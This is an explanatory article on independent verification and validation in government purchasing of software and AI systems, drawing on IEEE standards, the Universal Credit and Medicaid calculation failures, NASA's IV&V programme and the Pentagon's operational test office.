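# Independent verification and validation in government procurement of AI systems

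## What is independent verification and validation?

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is a check of a system by people who did not build it and do not answer to those who want it delivered. The US military and NASA have used it for decades on software whose failure could kill people or lose a mission. US federal rules also provide for it when a state builds a computer system to run welfare benefits. Governments now buy artificial intelligence for some of the same work. As with earlier systems, the company selling it and the officials who promised it both have reasons to believe that it works.

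The main standard for the practice is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. The US government adopted the first edition (IEEE, 1986) for federal use. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers off-the-shelf products as well as custom-built systems.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions of use. NASA's *IV&V Overview* expresses these as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) uses an older definition, in which validation means running the software and comparing the results with the specification. This definition is too narrow for a government buyer, because a system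 built faithfully to a bad specification would pass validation.

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, was such a system. A computer calculates each award for a monthly assessment period, which starts on the day of the month when the claimant first applied. Under regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013, the calculation starts from the wages the claimant received in that period. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, applied on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When a month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, she was paid early, so two months' wages could fall into one period and none into the next. In 2018, a claimant with these dates had five periods with one wage, three with two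 and four with none. Johnson's award varied from roughly £480 to more than £900, though her job and household had not changed.

The swings did not cancel out. Working parents may earn a set amount, the work allowance, before their benefit starts to fall, and they lose the use of it in a period without wages. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, puts the lost allowance at £1,168 a year, which is four allowances at the April 2020 rate. Since the benefit falls by 63p for each pound earned above the allowance, parents lose about £736 a year in benefit.

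Johnson and three other claimants sued. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the government had read regulation 54 correctly. So the software was doing what the rule required. But the government's barrister accepted that the result was arbitrary and had no policy reason behind it. The judges thought it might affect 85,000 people and ruled that the refusal to fix it was irrational. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) then set out a change under which only one set of monthly earnings counts in each period.

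Verification against regulation 54 would have found nothing wrong here, but validation could have exposed the fault, provided the testers used real payroll records. Lady Justice Rose noticed that one official's evidence appeared to assume employers would follow the tax authority's guidance and report the contracted pay date even when they paid early. Test cases built on that assumption would have hidden much of the fault.

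In Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, some states broke a sound rule, partly through faulty programming. States must judge each person's eligibility separately, using data already on file where they can. CMS, the federal agency in charge, warned state directors in *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) that some states were renewing whole households at once. If a parent did not return a form, the children lost their cover too, although children generally qualify at higher family incomes than adults do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Medicaid* (2024) that more than 400,000 eligible people lost cover this way. It also found that federal officials had previously failed to detect breaches of long-standing renewal rules. A tester could have caught this error with only the regulations and a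 made-up family of three to run through the system.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE (2005) defined three kinds of independence in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard, and NASA uses the same three today. One of them, technical independence, means that evaluators form their own understanding of the system and use their own methods and tests, so that they can catch errors the developers miss because of assumptions they share. Evaluators who have to use the developer's tools, such as a simulator too expensive to build twice, test those tools first.

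Managerial independence means that the evaluator is outside the organisation delivering the system and decides what to examine, how and when. The evaluator reports findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without the developers approving them first. Financial independence means that the organisation delivering the system does not control the evaluator's budget. Otherwise, a manager whose project is late can spend the testing money on finishing development.

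In a government purchase, the evaluator may depend on either of two parties that want the system delivered. One is the vendor, the company that sells it. The other is the programme office, the team inside the acquiring agency (the public body that buys and will use the system) that has to deliver on time and within budget. IEEE's wording separates the evaluator's funding only from the development organisation. The National Academies, in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, asked for a budget outside both the contractor and the programme team. The stricter wording suits public purchasing better, because a consultant whom the programme office hires, pays and can dismiss is independent only of the vendor.

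IEEE calls an arrangement with all three kinds of independence "classical", and recognises four weaker ones.

| Form | Who does the checking | What it gives up | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from development and programme management | None of the three kinds of independence | The strongest protection against shared errors and pressure |
| Modified | A firm chosen by the main contractor, which runs the whole project | Managerial independence: the evaluator reports to a company that builds some or all of the system | Less work for the acquiring agency |
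| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Some technical independence | Rapid feedback on unfinished work |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Part of all three: shared assumptions, peer pressure, a budget that the developers control | People who already know the system |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, attending the same reviews as the developers | Nearly all independence; they run no independent tests | Rapid feedback on whether the team followed its procedures |

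According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require the classical form where an error could cause death, mission failure, or significant social or financial loss. A system that can wrongly cut off benefits to hundreds of thousands of people meets that description. In the classical form, the checker can be a government body rather than a private contractor. The US Navy, for example, had one naval laboratory write the software for its Trident submarines and another check it.

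IEEE credits the modified form with full financial independence because the evaluator has a separate budget, but the National Academies committee pointed out that the evaluator takes both direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers do. The committee's view is more convincing, since a separate budget does not protect the evaluator's independence if the main contractor can cut it. However, Air Force representatives told the committee that the further a team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the people who could use them.

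### What IV&V is not

Developers should test their own work, but they test it against their own understanding of what the customer wanted. Quality assurance staff check that the developers followed their procedures and met their standards, but both groups report, at some level, to the same manager. Arthur and Nance argue that this leaves quality assurance staff with very little influence when quality conflicts with cost and schedule.

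A financial audit checks whether the accounts are accurate and the money went where it should, but a project can pass one even if its software does not work. Certification compares a product with fixed criteria. The certifier may be independent, but typically examines the product in general rather than one agency's configuration, meaning the exact model version, instructions, data sources, filters and connected tools in use. In red teaming, people attack a system or try to provoke it into bad behaviour. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but gives little idea of how often the system fails ordinary claimants.

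An IV&V team may use any of these as evidence, but its own task is wider and is supposed to run through the whole life of a system. In a tutorial on the subject, Florence complains that people talk of "doing IV&V on a document" when they have only reviewed one document, once.

### What an evaluator can change, and when

A purchase begins when the agency writes down its requirements. An evaluator involved at that stage can change the requirements themselves. In the Universal Credit case, a narrow exception for early paydays would have been enough, and it would have taken only some drafting time.

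The next stage is the solicitation, the document that invites bids. The agency can best set the evaluator's access, the tests and its own right to refuse a system that fails them at this stage, while bidders still want the work. The *IV&V Handbook* from MAMPU, the Malaysian government's modernisation agency, describes one model in which a procuring agency must hire its evaluator before it tenders for the development project. In the United States, a White House memorandum on buying AI directs agencies to include terms on performance validation and pre-award testing in their solicitations and contracts, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. At the award, the agency can still use test results from competing products to decide which one to buy. After the contract is signed, the evaluator can test only the winning product, and the agency has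 to negotiate with the vendor over any test the contract did not foresee.

Acceptance is the agency's decision that the vendor has delivered what the contract describes, so it depends mostly on verification. An evaluator can give the agency grounds to reject the delivery or demand repairs, but a vendor that has met a bad specification has a fair claim to payment.

The go-live decision, the formal decision to put the system into use, calls for validation. The best evidence comes from an operational test with typical users under realistic conditions. At this stage, an evaluator can still press for a delay, a small pilot, or a period of running the old and new systems side by side. After launch, monitoring can reveal faults, and the agency can correct them or switch the system off, but people may already have missed rent payments. Repairs also cost more by then. One British official put the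 cheapest rebuild of the Universal Credit calculator at about £7.35 million, though the judges did not accept that the existing program could not be modified.

### Independence is not authority

An evaluator can be fully independent and still be ignored if it lacks testing authority, meaning the formal powers to obtain access, choose tests, report beyond the programme, and delay or block use. Someone can also have authority without independence. For example, a programme manager can halt a launch but has strong reasons to let it go ahead.

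The US rule on state benefits systems gives the evaluator a strong reporting power but no power to stop a launch. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the federal department may require IV&V for a project in trouble, such as one at risk of missing a statutory deadline. The evaluator reviews the project, makes recommendations, and must send its results to the federal agencies at the same time as to the state. It must also be independent of the state unless the department grants an exception.

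The evaluator's other powers depend on access. Access can range from a login and a user manual to source code, operating logs, the model itself and the staff who will use it. The practical test is whether the evaluator or the vendor decides what the evaluator sees. The power to choose tests overlaps with managerial independence, which already includes the right to decide what to examine. But that right is of little use unless the vendor and the programme office are obliged to provide the system, the data and enough time.

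The power to report beyond the programme goes further than IEEE's definition of independence, which requires findings to reach the developers and the programme's managers, the people most committed to delivery. An evaluator with this power can also take the findings to the head of the agency, a funding department, a legislature or the public. The power to delay or block a system varies in strength. In its weakest form, officials must answer the evaluator in writing. In a stronger form, a named official must sign a waiver, which records a decision to proceed without a check that the rules require. In the strongest form, the system cannot go live until the evaluator agrees.

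### Why AI strains the method

Verification needs a written rule to compare the software with. A programmer who codes the Medicaid rule can point to the lines that apply it. A system trained on examples learns its behaviour from data, so no line of its code corresponds to "judge each member of the family separately". An agency can still write that requirement down, but the evaluator can check it mainly by sampling cases and counting errors. The error count is a poor guide to how the system will handle cases unlike those in the sample, so evaluators have to rely more on validation.

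The vendor cannot always open the system up for inspection either, since it may have built its product on another company's AI model. The closest guidance in IEEE's 2004 edition is an annex on reused software, which covers cases where the evaluator lacks the documents that normal checks need. It suggests running the software on a range of inputs and judging the outputs (black-box testing), reviewing the developer's own test results, or studying how the software performed elsewhere. IEEE acknowledges that black-box tests miss any error that does not show in the outputs, that a developer's results are not fully independent evidence, and that a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. These methods and their weaknesses apply almost unchanged to a product built on another company's AI model.

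The system can also change after the agency buys it. The model's developer can replace the model on its own servers, and the vendor can alter the instructions or filters, so that the configuration in use is no longer the one the evaluator tested. Sometimes vendors use AI that the agency didn't ask for. PilieroMazza's *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies* notes that the White House memorandum on buying AI warns about this practice and advises agencies to require disclosure in the solicitation where the risk merits it.

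## How does NASA check software independently, and is it worth the cost?

NASA has had independent checks on its most critical software since 1988. The programme has much of what advocates of IV&V ask for, including a permanent staff and a budget that project managers do not control. Auditors and researchers have examined it for decades, and their findings are more mixed than NASA's publicity suggests.

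### From Challenger to Fairmont

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In response to a presidential commission's investigation, NASA created what is now its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), a report by the agency's internal auditor, the NASA Office of Inspector General, traces IV&V at NASA to the same commission. The specific advice on software came two years later from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council learned that the company writing the Shuttle's software was also verifying and validating it, and told NASA to give IV&V to a body outside both the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle. Independent checks on the Shuttle's software began that year.

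In NASA's 1992 budget, Congress directed the agency to provide $10 million to West Virginia University for an IV&V facility. The building, completed in Fairmont in 1994, became the programme's permanent home. By 2014 the programme had 273 staff, of whom 224 were contractors. Most of NASA's checkers therefore work for private companies, as many of the developers do, but their pay comes from the IV&V programme rather than from the missions.

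### One project's path through the programme

NPR 7150.2, NASA's rulebook for software engineering, requires IV&V for certain projects. *SWE-141*, NASA's handbook page on this rule, lists human spaceflight, projects costing more than $1 billion and those carrying significant radioactive material. IV&V is also mandatory for projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, and for some cheaper ones, if NASA has put the payload in one of the two classes where it tolerates the least risk. For example, a $600 million planetary probe must have IV&V if its payload is in one of those classes.

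The head of a mission directorate, a division of NASA that runs a group of missions, can add other projects. Earlier versions of the rule gave that power to the chief of safety and mission assurance. The change is a small step away from independence, because the new decision-maker is responsible for flying missions.

The programme manager must arrange IV&V. Work should start around the first major decision point, when NASA judges whether the project is feasible, and no later than the review of system requirements. The Fairmont facility does the work unless NASA approves another provider, and no company associated with the developer may do it.

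The IV&V team first negotiates a written plan with the project. According to *IVV 09-1* (2023), the technical procedure of NASA's IV&V facility, the plan sets out the tasks, their timing and the team's rights of access to proprietary and classified material. The team cannot examine everything, so it ranks the parts of the software by the risk they pose to safety and the mission. Code that steers a probe into orbit would get close attention, while code that compresses pictures might get very little. The team revises the ranking as the design changes.

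The analysts then work through the probe's concept documents, requirements, design, code and test plans. They ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it should not, and whether it will respond properly when something else goes wrong. They read the requirements as a set, because each one can be sound even if the whole set fails to meet the mission's needs.

An analyst who finds a problem writes it up in a Technical Issue Memorandum. Issues in the two most serious grades go through an extra internal review before they are sent to the project. The team tracks every issue until it is closed. At each milestone review, the team tells managers which serious issues remain, whether the work meets the criteria for that milestone and what they should do next.

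If the project's managers disagree with the team, it can go to its own management. The facility reports to Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland and works on behalf of the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. But Goddard also builds spacecraft, so on Goddard's own missions the team is less separate from the developers than the National Research Council wanted for the Shuttle.

The IV&V team cannot order anyone to fix a problem. The project's managers use its reports to make decisions, and they can accept a risk and carry on. The Shuttle's evaluators had more power. Before each flight, the IV&V contractor had to sign off that every critical issue had been dealt with, and its statement formed part of NASA's certificate that the Shuttle was ready to fly (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004, *Defect evolution in a product line environment*).

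Even there, NASA often responded to an issue by leaving the code alone. Any change to flight software can introduce a new fault, so NASA put off fixing harmless issues until it had another reason to change the same module. In mid-1999, 312 issues were still open, but nearly all were minor, so judging the software by that count alone would have made it seem much worse than it was.

### Who gets checked, and who does not

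A project can meet the criteria for IV&V and still not get it. For 2014, NASA identified 17 projects that met the criteria and funded IV&V for 13 of them. The other four were three Earth-observing satellites and a communications satellite. NASA would have funded IV&V for only nine projects if Congress had not added $7.8 million to the president's request.

The programme spent $37.5 million in 2013, of which $25.2 million paid for IV&V services and $12.3 million for facilities and running the programme. Under the original grant, the university's research corporation was supposed to pay the running costs of the Fairmont building once the corporation owned it. NASA agreed in 1993 to pay them instead, and over the next 20 years it spent $82.8 million, including $993,000 for a new roof, though it did not own the building. In 2013 NASA paid $3.41 million to run that building and $556,128 to rent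 a larger space next door.

The NASA Office of Inspector General estimated that moving the programme out of its facility could save up to $9.7 million over four years. Since $7.8 million had paid for four extra projects in 2014, the savings might have covered about one more project each year. Financial independence did not give the programme a large enough budget or ensure that it spent the money well.

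A project that qualifies but receives no funding must either pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. If it pays, the people being checked regain control of the budget for checking them. In January 2013 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of senior safety specialists reporting to NASA and Congress, urged the agency to document its reasons whenever it accepted the risk of going without IV&V. NASA revised its guidance that December, but the auditors found that the new text still did not explicitly require a reason for a waiver. NASA agreed to correct this by June 2015.

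The auditors illustrated the problem with TDRS-K, a satellite that relays communications for other spacecraft. NASA had identified its software as a candidate for IV&V in 2009 but had no money to examine it. The project's managers arranged extra checks that were independent technically, but not managerially or financially. After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyro, which senses the satellite's orientation, interfere with orbit operations. The satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit, and ground controllers had to send up a software change.

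The auditors said that IV&V might not have found the fault, but they established that the IV&V programme had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk function and could have examined the software controlling the gyro. The case suggests that IV&V could have helped, but one fault in one satellite cannot show how often it would. There is better evidence of a problem with records, because nobody had entered the fault in the project's risk database, where the managers of a similar satellite could have learned from it. The next satellite in the series, TDRS-L, was one of the four projects that had no IV&V funding in 2014.

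An earlier audit found that NASA did not know all the projects it should consider for IV&V (summary reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, 2003). NASA had never given the IV&V facility a complete list of its software projects, so the facility's staff contacted NASA centres and searched the agency's websites. They still missed some, including a $72 million laboratory for experiments on the International Space Station. The laboratory's managers assessed whether it needed IV&V only after the auditors raised it, and concluded that it did.

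The same audit found that NASA's contract with the California Institute of Technology, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, did not mention NASA's IV&V policy. The laboratory builds many of NASA's planetary probes, but the policy applied there only as far as the contract specified. NASA's managers told the auditors that adding the requirement to the existing contract would be neither prudent nor cost-effective, so it had to wait for the next one, which took effect in October 2003. NASA could not easily add IV&V to a contract with a laboratory that worked almost entirely for it, so an agency buying a commercial AI product should expect more trouble.

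### Does IV&V find faults that developers miss?

NASA's Langley Research Center funded the nearest thing to a controlled experiment, at Virginia Tech. *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences* (Arthur and Groener, 1997) dates it to autumn 1995. Two groups built a product from the same requirements, but only one had an IV&V team. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that this group found its errors earlier, spent less time removing them and produced a more robust system. According to Arthur and Nance, it found errors a full development phase earlier and removed them with half the effort. They also say that both groups had verification and validation, but only one had an independent team doing it. If so, the experiment tested the effect of independence itself, which few studies have done.

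However, the study had only one group of each kind. The researchers reported statistical tests, but no test on the faults can rule out that one group had better programmers. Zelkowitz and Rus, who favour IV&V, call the study small.

Zelkowitz and Rus's own study had far more data, covering 777 issues that the Shuttle's IV&V contractor raised between 1988 and mid-1999. Most were minor, and about a third concerned mismatches between the software and its documentation. Of the 164 more serious issues, 80 led to proposed changes in the software. Zelkowitz and Rus count 13 of these as possible defects that could have endangered a mission. The contractor found eight of the 13 before the developer released the software to NASA.

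These numbers are small compared with the developer's own. Over ten releases, the company writing the primary flight software recorded 1,095 defects, while the IV&V contractor raised 51 of the more serious issues. The contractor's contribution was greatest late in the process, after the developer had finished most of its own checks.

IV&V cost $3 million to $3.5 million a year in the late 1990s, about 3% of the budget for developing and assuring the software. If spending ran at that level throughout, it averaged $400,000 to $500,000 for each of the 80 proposed changes, or $2.5 million to $3 million for each of the 13 most serious. That is modest when a single fault might destroy a spacecraft and kill its crew, but it would be harder to justify for a system whose faults an agency could easily correct after launch.

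Zelkowitz and Rus also compare the Shuttle's record before and after IV&V. Nine defects of the most severe class, which could cause an explosion or loss of control, flew in software that predated IV&V. Only one flew afterwards, in code that never ran. The drop is encouraging, but NASA also made many other changes after Challenger. The software was also maturing, with each release changing only about 6% of its core, and there had been less time to find faults in the newest releases. Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge that other improvements may have affected how soon errors were found. NASA's IV&V facility funded part of their research.

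In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (1997), Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues examined a smaller Shuttle project, which updated the spacecraft's stored flight data on the day of launch. They extracted 695 separate errors from 100 issue reports and recorded the phase in which the evaluators had found each one. The evaluators found 88% of the errors before coding began in components that came with the usual requirements and design documents, but only 25% in components without a full set.

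This is the study's most useful result for software buyers. To check software early, evaluators need material to review during development. If the vendor provides only a finished product, evaluators find the faults only when they are expensive to fix.

The study is much weaker on cost. Neal and colleagues had no data on repair costs and did not rank the errors by severity. They took their savings estimates from older studies of other projects. They also treated the small number of errors found during final testing as a sign that few remained, but they counted only the errors the evaluators found, so a low count could equally mean that the evaluators had missed some. One author worked for the IV&V contractor, and the contractor's manager assigned each report to a phase.

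### The trial that went badly

In 1981 Goddard's Software Engineering Laboratory, which studied ground software for supporting satellites, reported a trial with much less favorable results. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared two projects that had an independent checking team with two earlier projects that did not. The team verified the requirements and design, ran its own system tests and reported everything it found, but fixed nothing. Its work added 16% to 18% to the development effort. The laboratory set targets for seven measures.

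| Measure | Target | Result with independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of all errors recorded from coding onwards | Half the earlier share | 84% to 90% lower |
| Complex design errors, as a share of all design errors | Half the earlier share | No improvement: 23% and 26%, against 18% and 23% |
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | Half the earlier share | Less than 30% lower |
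| Relative cost of correcting those late errors | 20% to 25% lower | Unchanged |
| Share of cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Lower than before | Slightly lower, and equal to the laboratory's average |
| Errors in operation | Below the average of 0.5 to 0.6 per thousand lines of code | Above average in both projects |
| Developers' cost per thousand lines | No more than the average of 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

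Only the first result was a clear success. The two projects, including the checkers, cost about 85% more than the earlier pair, and the software was no better in use. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the added cost because the earlier projects were cheaper than usual. Page's figures imply an increase of about 50% over the laboratory's average, which is still far more than the laboratory expected. Much of the increase came from the extra work developers had to do to deal with the checking team.

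Page attributed the poor results to the small size of the projects and to the many mistakes people made in the laboratory's first attempt. Page expected checks of this kind to pay for themselves on ground software that took at least 10 to 12 staff-years to build, or on flight software about half that size, where reliability matters more. The trial is also weak evidence about classical IV&V because the checkers worked for the same contractor as the developers, though in a different part of it. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, published later, nevertheless concluded that the method had neither helped the process nor improved the product in these cases.

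The laboratory kept using independent checks. In 1992 it moved functional system testing from its developers to a separate test team, which also took over acceptance testing. *Improving the Software Testing Process* reports that nine projects had used this arrangement when it was written.

The trial is good evidence against adding a full IV&V team to every small, low-risk purchase. Both the trial and the favourable studies found that independent readers are good at catching unclear or mistaken requirements, so an agency with little money for IV&V should probably spend it on reviewing requirements first.

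### Why the return is not 83 to 1

In 2006 NASA's IV&V facility claimed a return of 83 to 1, and a benefit of $1.6 billion that year from avoiding the risk of rework. The facility relied on the common assumption that an error becomes more expensive to fix the later someone finds it. It weighted each issue by the phase in which its evaluators found it. An issue found in the requirements got a weight of 200, because the facility assumed that fixing it in operation would cost 200 times as much. The 794 issues found in the requirements added up to 158,800, and issues from later phases brought the total to 186,505. Dividing by all 2,239 issues gave an average of 83, which the facility multiplied by the $19 million it had spent on IV&V that year to get the $1.6 billion.

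But 83 is only the average weight of an issue. A return on investment compares the money saved with the money spent, and this calculation doesn't include the cost of any repair. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find an issue in the requirements, and the issue has a weight of 200, meaning it would cost 200 times as much to fix in operation. If the early repair costs $100, the later one would cost $20,000, so finding the issue early saves $19,900, about twice the cost of finding it. If the early repair costs $1,000, the saving is $199,000, about 20 times the cost of finding it.

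The calculation also assumed that nobody else would have found any of these issues before the software went into use, but the Shuttle's record shows that developers find most of their own errors. The facility gives an issue found in design a weight of 40, so if the developers would have caught a requirements error in design, finding it earlier makes the repair five times cheaper, not 200 times.

A NASA study in 2008 reported returns on IV&V ranging from 1.5 to 12. Hunt (2012), in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*, quotes the study's explanation that the team could find no common method of calculation, and that even case studies using the same method produced different values. The values differ partly because nobody can observe when the developers would have found an error on their own, so each analyst has to guess. Hunt notes that most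 studies assume the error would have survived until the system was in use, which is the guess most favourable to IV&V. Analysts also disagree about how much the cost of fixing an error rises the later it is found. Neal and colleagues cite a factor of 100 between requirements and operation, half of what NASA's facility assumed.

Other estimates are lower. In a 1981 study by Radatz, reported by Arthur and Nance, IV&V recovered 92% to 180% of its cost when it began with the requirements, but only 20% to 28% when it began at the coding stage. Zelkowitz and Rus cite a return of 1.3 to 1.8 on similar NASA software. These figures also rest on assumptions, but they are far more believable than 83. They suggest that IV&V may roughly pay for itself if it starts early and probably loses money if it starts late. An agency should therefore buy it mainly to prevent failures that would do serious harm,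 and treat any savings on repairs as a secondary benefit.

### When NASA bought a service

NASA's IV&V programme developed around spacecraft that the agency owned. For trips to the International Space Station, NASA began buying flights from companies that designed and owned their spacecraft. Boeing, one of these companies, launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight in December 2019. Starliner's clock was wrong by about 11 hours because the software had read the time from the rocket too early. The capsule fired its thrusters at the wrong moments, used too much fuel and could not reach the station. While it was in orbit, engineers found a second software error that could have caused the capsule to collide with its service module after the two separated for landing. They corrected it hours before the capsule came down.

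Boeing had tested the software on separate segments of the mission but had not run one continuous simulation from launch to docking, which would probably have exposed the clock error. A joint NASA and Boeing team eventually made 80 recommendations, including a full end-to-end test before each flight.

NASA also faulted its own oversight. In February 2020 Doug Loverro, then the head of human spaceflight, said it had been insufficient. When NASA presented the team's final recommendations that July, Steve Stich, the manager of its commercial crew programme, said staff had given more attention to SpaceX, the other company selling crew flights, because its methods were newer to them. They had placed too few people in Boeing's software work. NASA had decades of experience with IV&V and the power to refuse to put astronauts aboard, but it had relaxed its scrutiny of Boeing, the supplier it knew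 best. Boeing repeated the test flight in May 2022 at its own expense, and this time the capsule reached the station.

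## How does the Pentagon test systems independently of the people buying them?

NASA's IV&V team reports to managers inside NASA. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has a test office that also reports to Congress, and the department cannot move a major weapon into full production until Congress has the office's findings. The office and its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, are both called DOT&E. The armed services run operational tests through their own agencies, but DOT&E's staff approve the test plans, observe the tests and judge the results.

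### Why Congress created DOT&E

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect US Army tanks from low-flying aircraft. The Army began buying the gun before realistic tests had shown that it worked. In 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, the Secretary of Defense cancelled the gun because it had performed little better than existing weapons in operational tests.

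In a letter to the current Secretary, Senator Warren's office (2026) lists the gun's test failures and malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam among the scandals that had already led Congress to create DOT&E in 1983. The Senate backed the idea by 91 votes to 5. The existing test organisations each belonged to the service that wanted the weapon.

Three years later, Congress added live-fire tests, in which testers fire real munitions at a system or fire the system's own munitions at real targets. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, describes the dispute behind this change. Air Force colonel James Burton struggled for years to get the Army to fire anti-tank weapons at its Bradley armoured vehicle loaded with the fuel and ammunition it would carry in combat.

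### What the law lets the Director do

The Director's powers come mainly from sections 139 and 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code. Section 139 appears in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, and section 4171 appears in its *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*.

Section 139 provides managerial independence. The President appoints a civilian Director, whom the Senate must confirm, and must tell Congress the reasons for removing a Director. The Director can report concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and the office's staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition.

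Before a major programme can start its operational test, the Director must approve the plan and its funding in writing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the office approved 87 plans for individual tests and 28 overall test strategies in the year to September 2025. The office rejected one of each because the programmes lacked the resources to check that their simulations were realistic. More often, it attaches conditions to its approval, such as testing every capability the system is supposed to have.

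The Director can see any record in the department that the Director considers necessary, and can send observers to any operational test. The right to see records covers only those the department holds, and section 139 does not clearly oblige a vendor to hand over internal test results it has not shared.

Section 4171 keeps the vendor's employees out of the operational test of a major programme, unless the military plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. Companies that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The exception for support staff makes sense for a jet engine that only the manufacturer can service, but if a vendor hosts an AI product and updates it every week, the exception could let the vendor's engineers work on the system throughout the test.

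Financial independence is weaker. The money for an operational test comes from the budget of the programme being tested, so the managers of a late or expensive programme have a reason to want a smaller test. The Director's power to approve the funding is the main protection against this. The President's budget has a separate line for the Director's own office, but the Secretary of Defense decides how much to request.

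The Director's strongest power is over production. The military usually buys a small first batch of a weapon, called low-rate initial production, and uses some of it for testing. The department cannot make a final decision to go beyond this batch until the Director has reported to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary receives the same text and can add comments but cannot edit it. A study based only on computer models or programme documents does not count as an operational test.

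The Director has no veto, because the law requires a report, but the report need not be favourable. As POGO notes, the Secretary can order full production, and Congress can pay for it, even when the report describes serious deficiencies. This happened with the F-35 fighter jet. The department can also put a weapon into use before the production decision, and the Director then only has to report as soon as practicable. A rule tied to the production decision fits software poorly, because an agency can copy a program to every base in an afternoon, so the first batch and the full production run may be the same.

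DOT&E cannot stop a purchase, so it relies mostly on publicity. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) that when the office publishes its annual report, the press covers it and Congress pays attention. He doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had enough influence to get problems fixed.

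### From prototype to verdict

The Army's new infantry rifle, the XM7, which has a computerised sight, shows how the stages differ. In developmental tests, engineers check prototypes against the contract and its technical specifications, for example by measuring accuracy on a range. This is verification, and the manufacturer may do much of it. Under Section 139, DOT&E can only advise at this stage.

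The operational test is the validation step, in which ordinary soldiers use rifles built to the final design on realistic missions. A soldier with an XM7 carries 140 rounds, compared with 210 for the older M4, so a rifle that meets its specification could still leave a squad worse off because it runs out of ammunition sooner. POGO argues that only testing the rifle, sight, ammunition and tactics together can show whether this happens.

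DOT&E then evaluates the equipment together with the unit that uses it. The equivalent for an AI product would be to test caseworkers using the software on real cases, rather than the model's answers to a set of questions. The office judges three qualities separately.

| Verdict | What it means | Systems that passed in fiscal 2025 | Systems that passed in the previous nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
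| Effective | A unit can complete its missions with the system | 4 of 11 | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | The system is reliable, available and safe, and users have adequate training | 3 of 13 | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | The system can withstand attack, including cyberattack | 6 of 12 | 40 of 132 (30%) |

According to POGO, DOT&E found that the XM7 with its sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. Reliability is part of suitability, so the rifle could be rated poorly on suitability even if it shot well. Survivability matters less for a rifle than for a vehicle, and live-fire tests of the XM7 would mostly measure its bullets' effect on a target.

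About half of the systems in the nine-year record fell short on effectiveness, although they had reached the operational stage. Some programme managers may have known about the faults and gone ahead anyway. Even so, the record is strong evidence that a vendor's successful development tests do not prove a product will work.

The 2025 pass rates for effectiveness and suitability look worse, but they cover too few systems to show a trend. More worryingly, the office could not reach a full verdict in 10 of that year's 28 system evaluations because early tests and early use had produced too little data. It judged the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 cases.

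### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military staff. He also told officials to end its contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

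The department added in a press release that it wanted to place more trust in the services. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary and acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but burdensome, that its scope had grown over the years, and that scaling it back might make sense. Hegseth made a broader argument in November 2025, as quoted by Military Times (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Slow acquisition adds operational risk because troops have to fight with worse weapons while they wait years for better ones.

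Critics objected that the services would go back to judging their own tests. LaPlante said the department needed someone other than the builders and programme managers to confirm that it had tested properly. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

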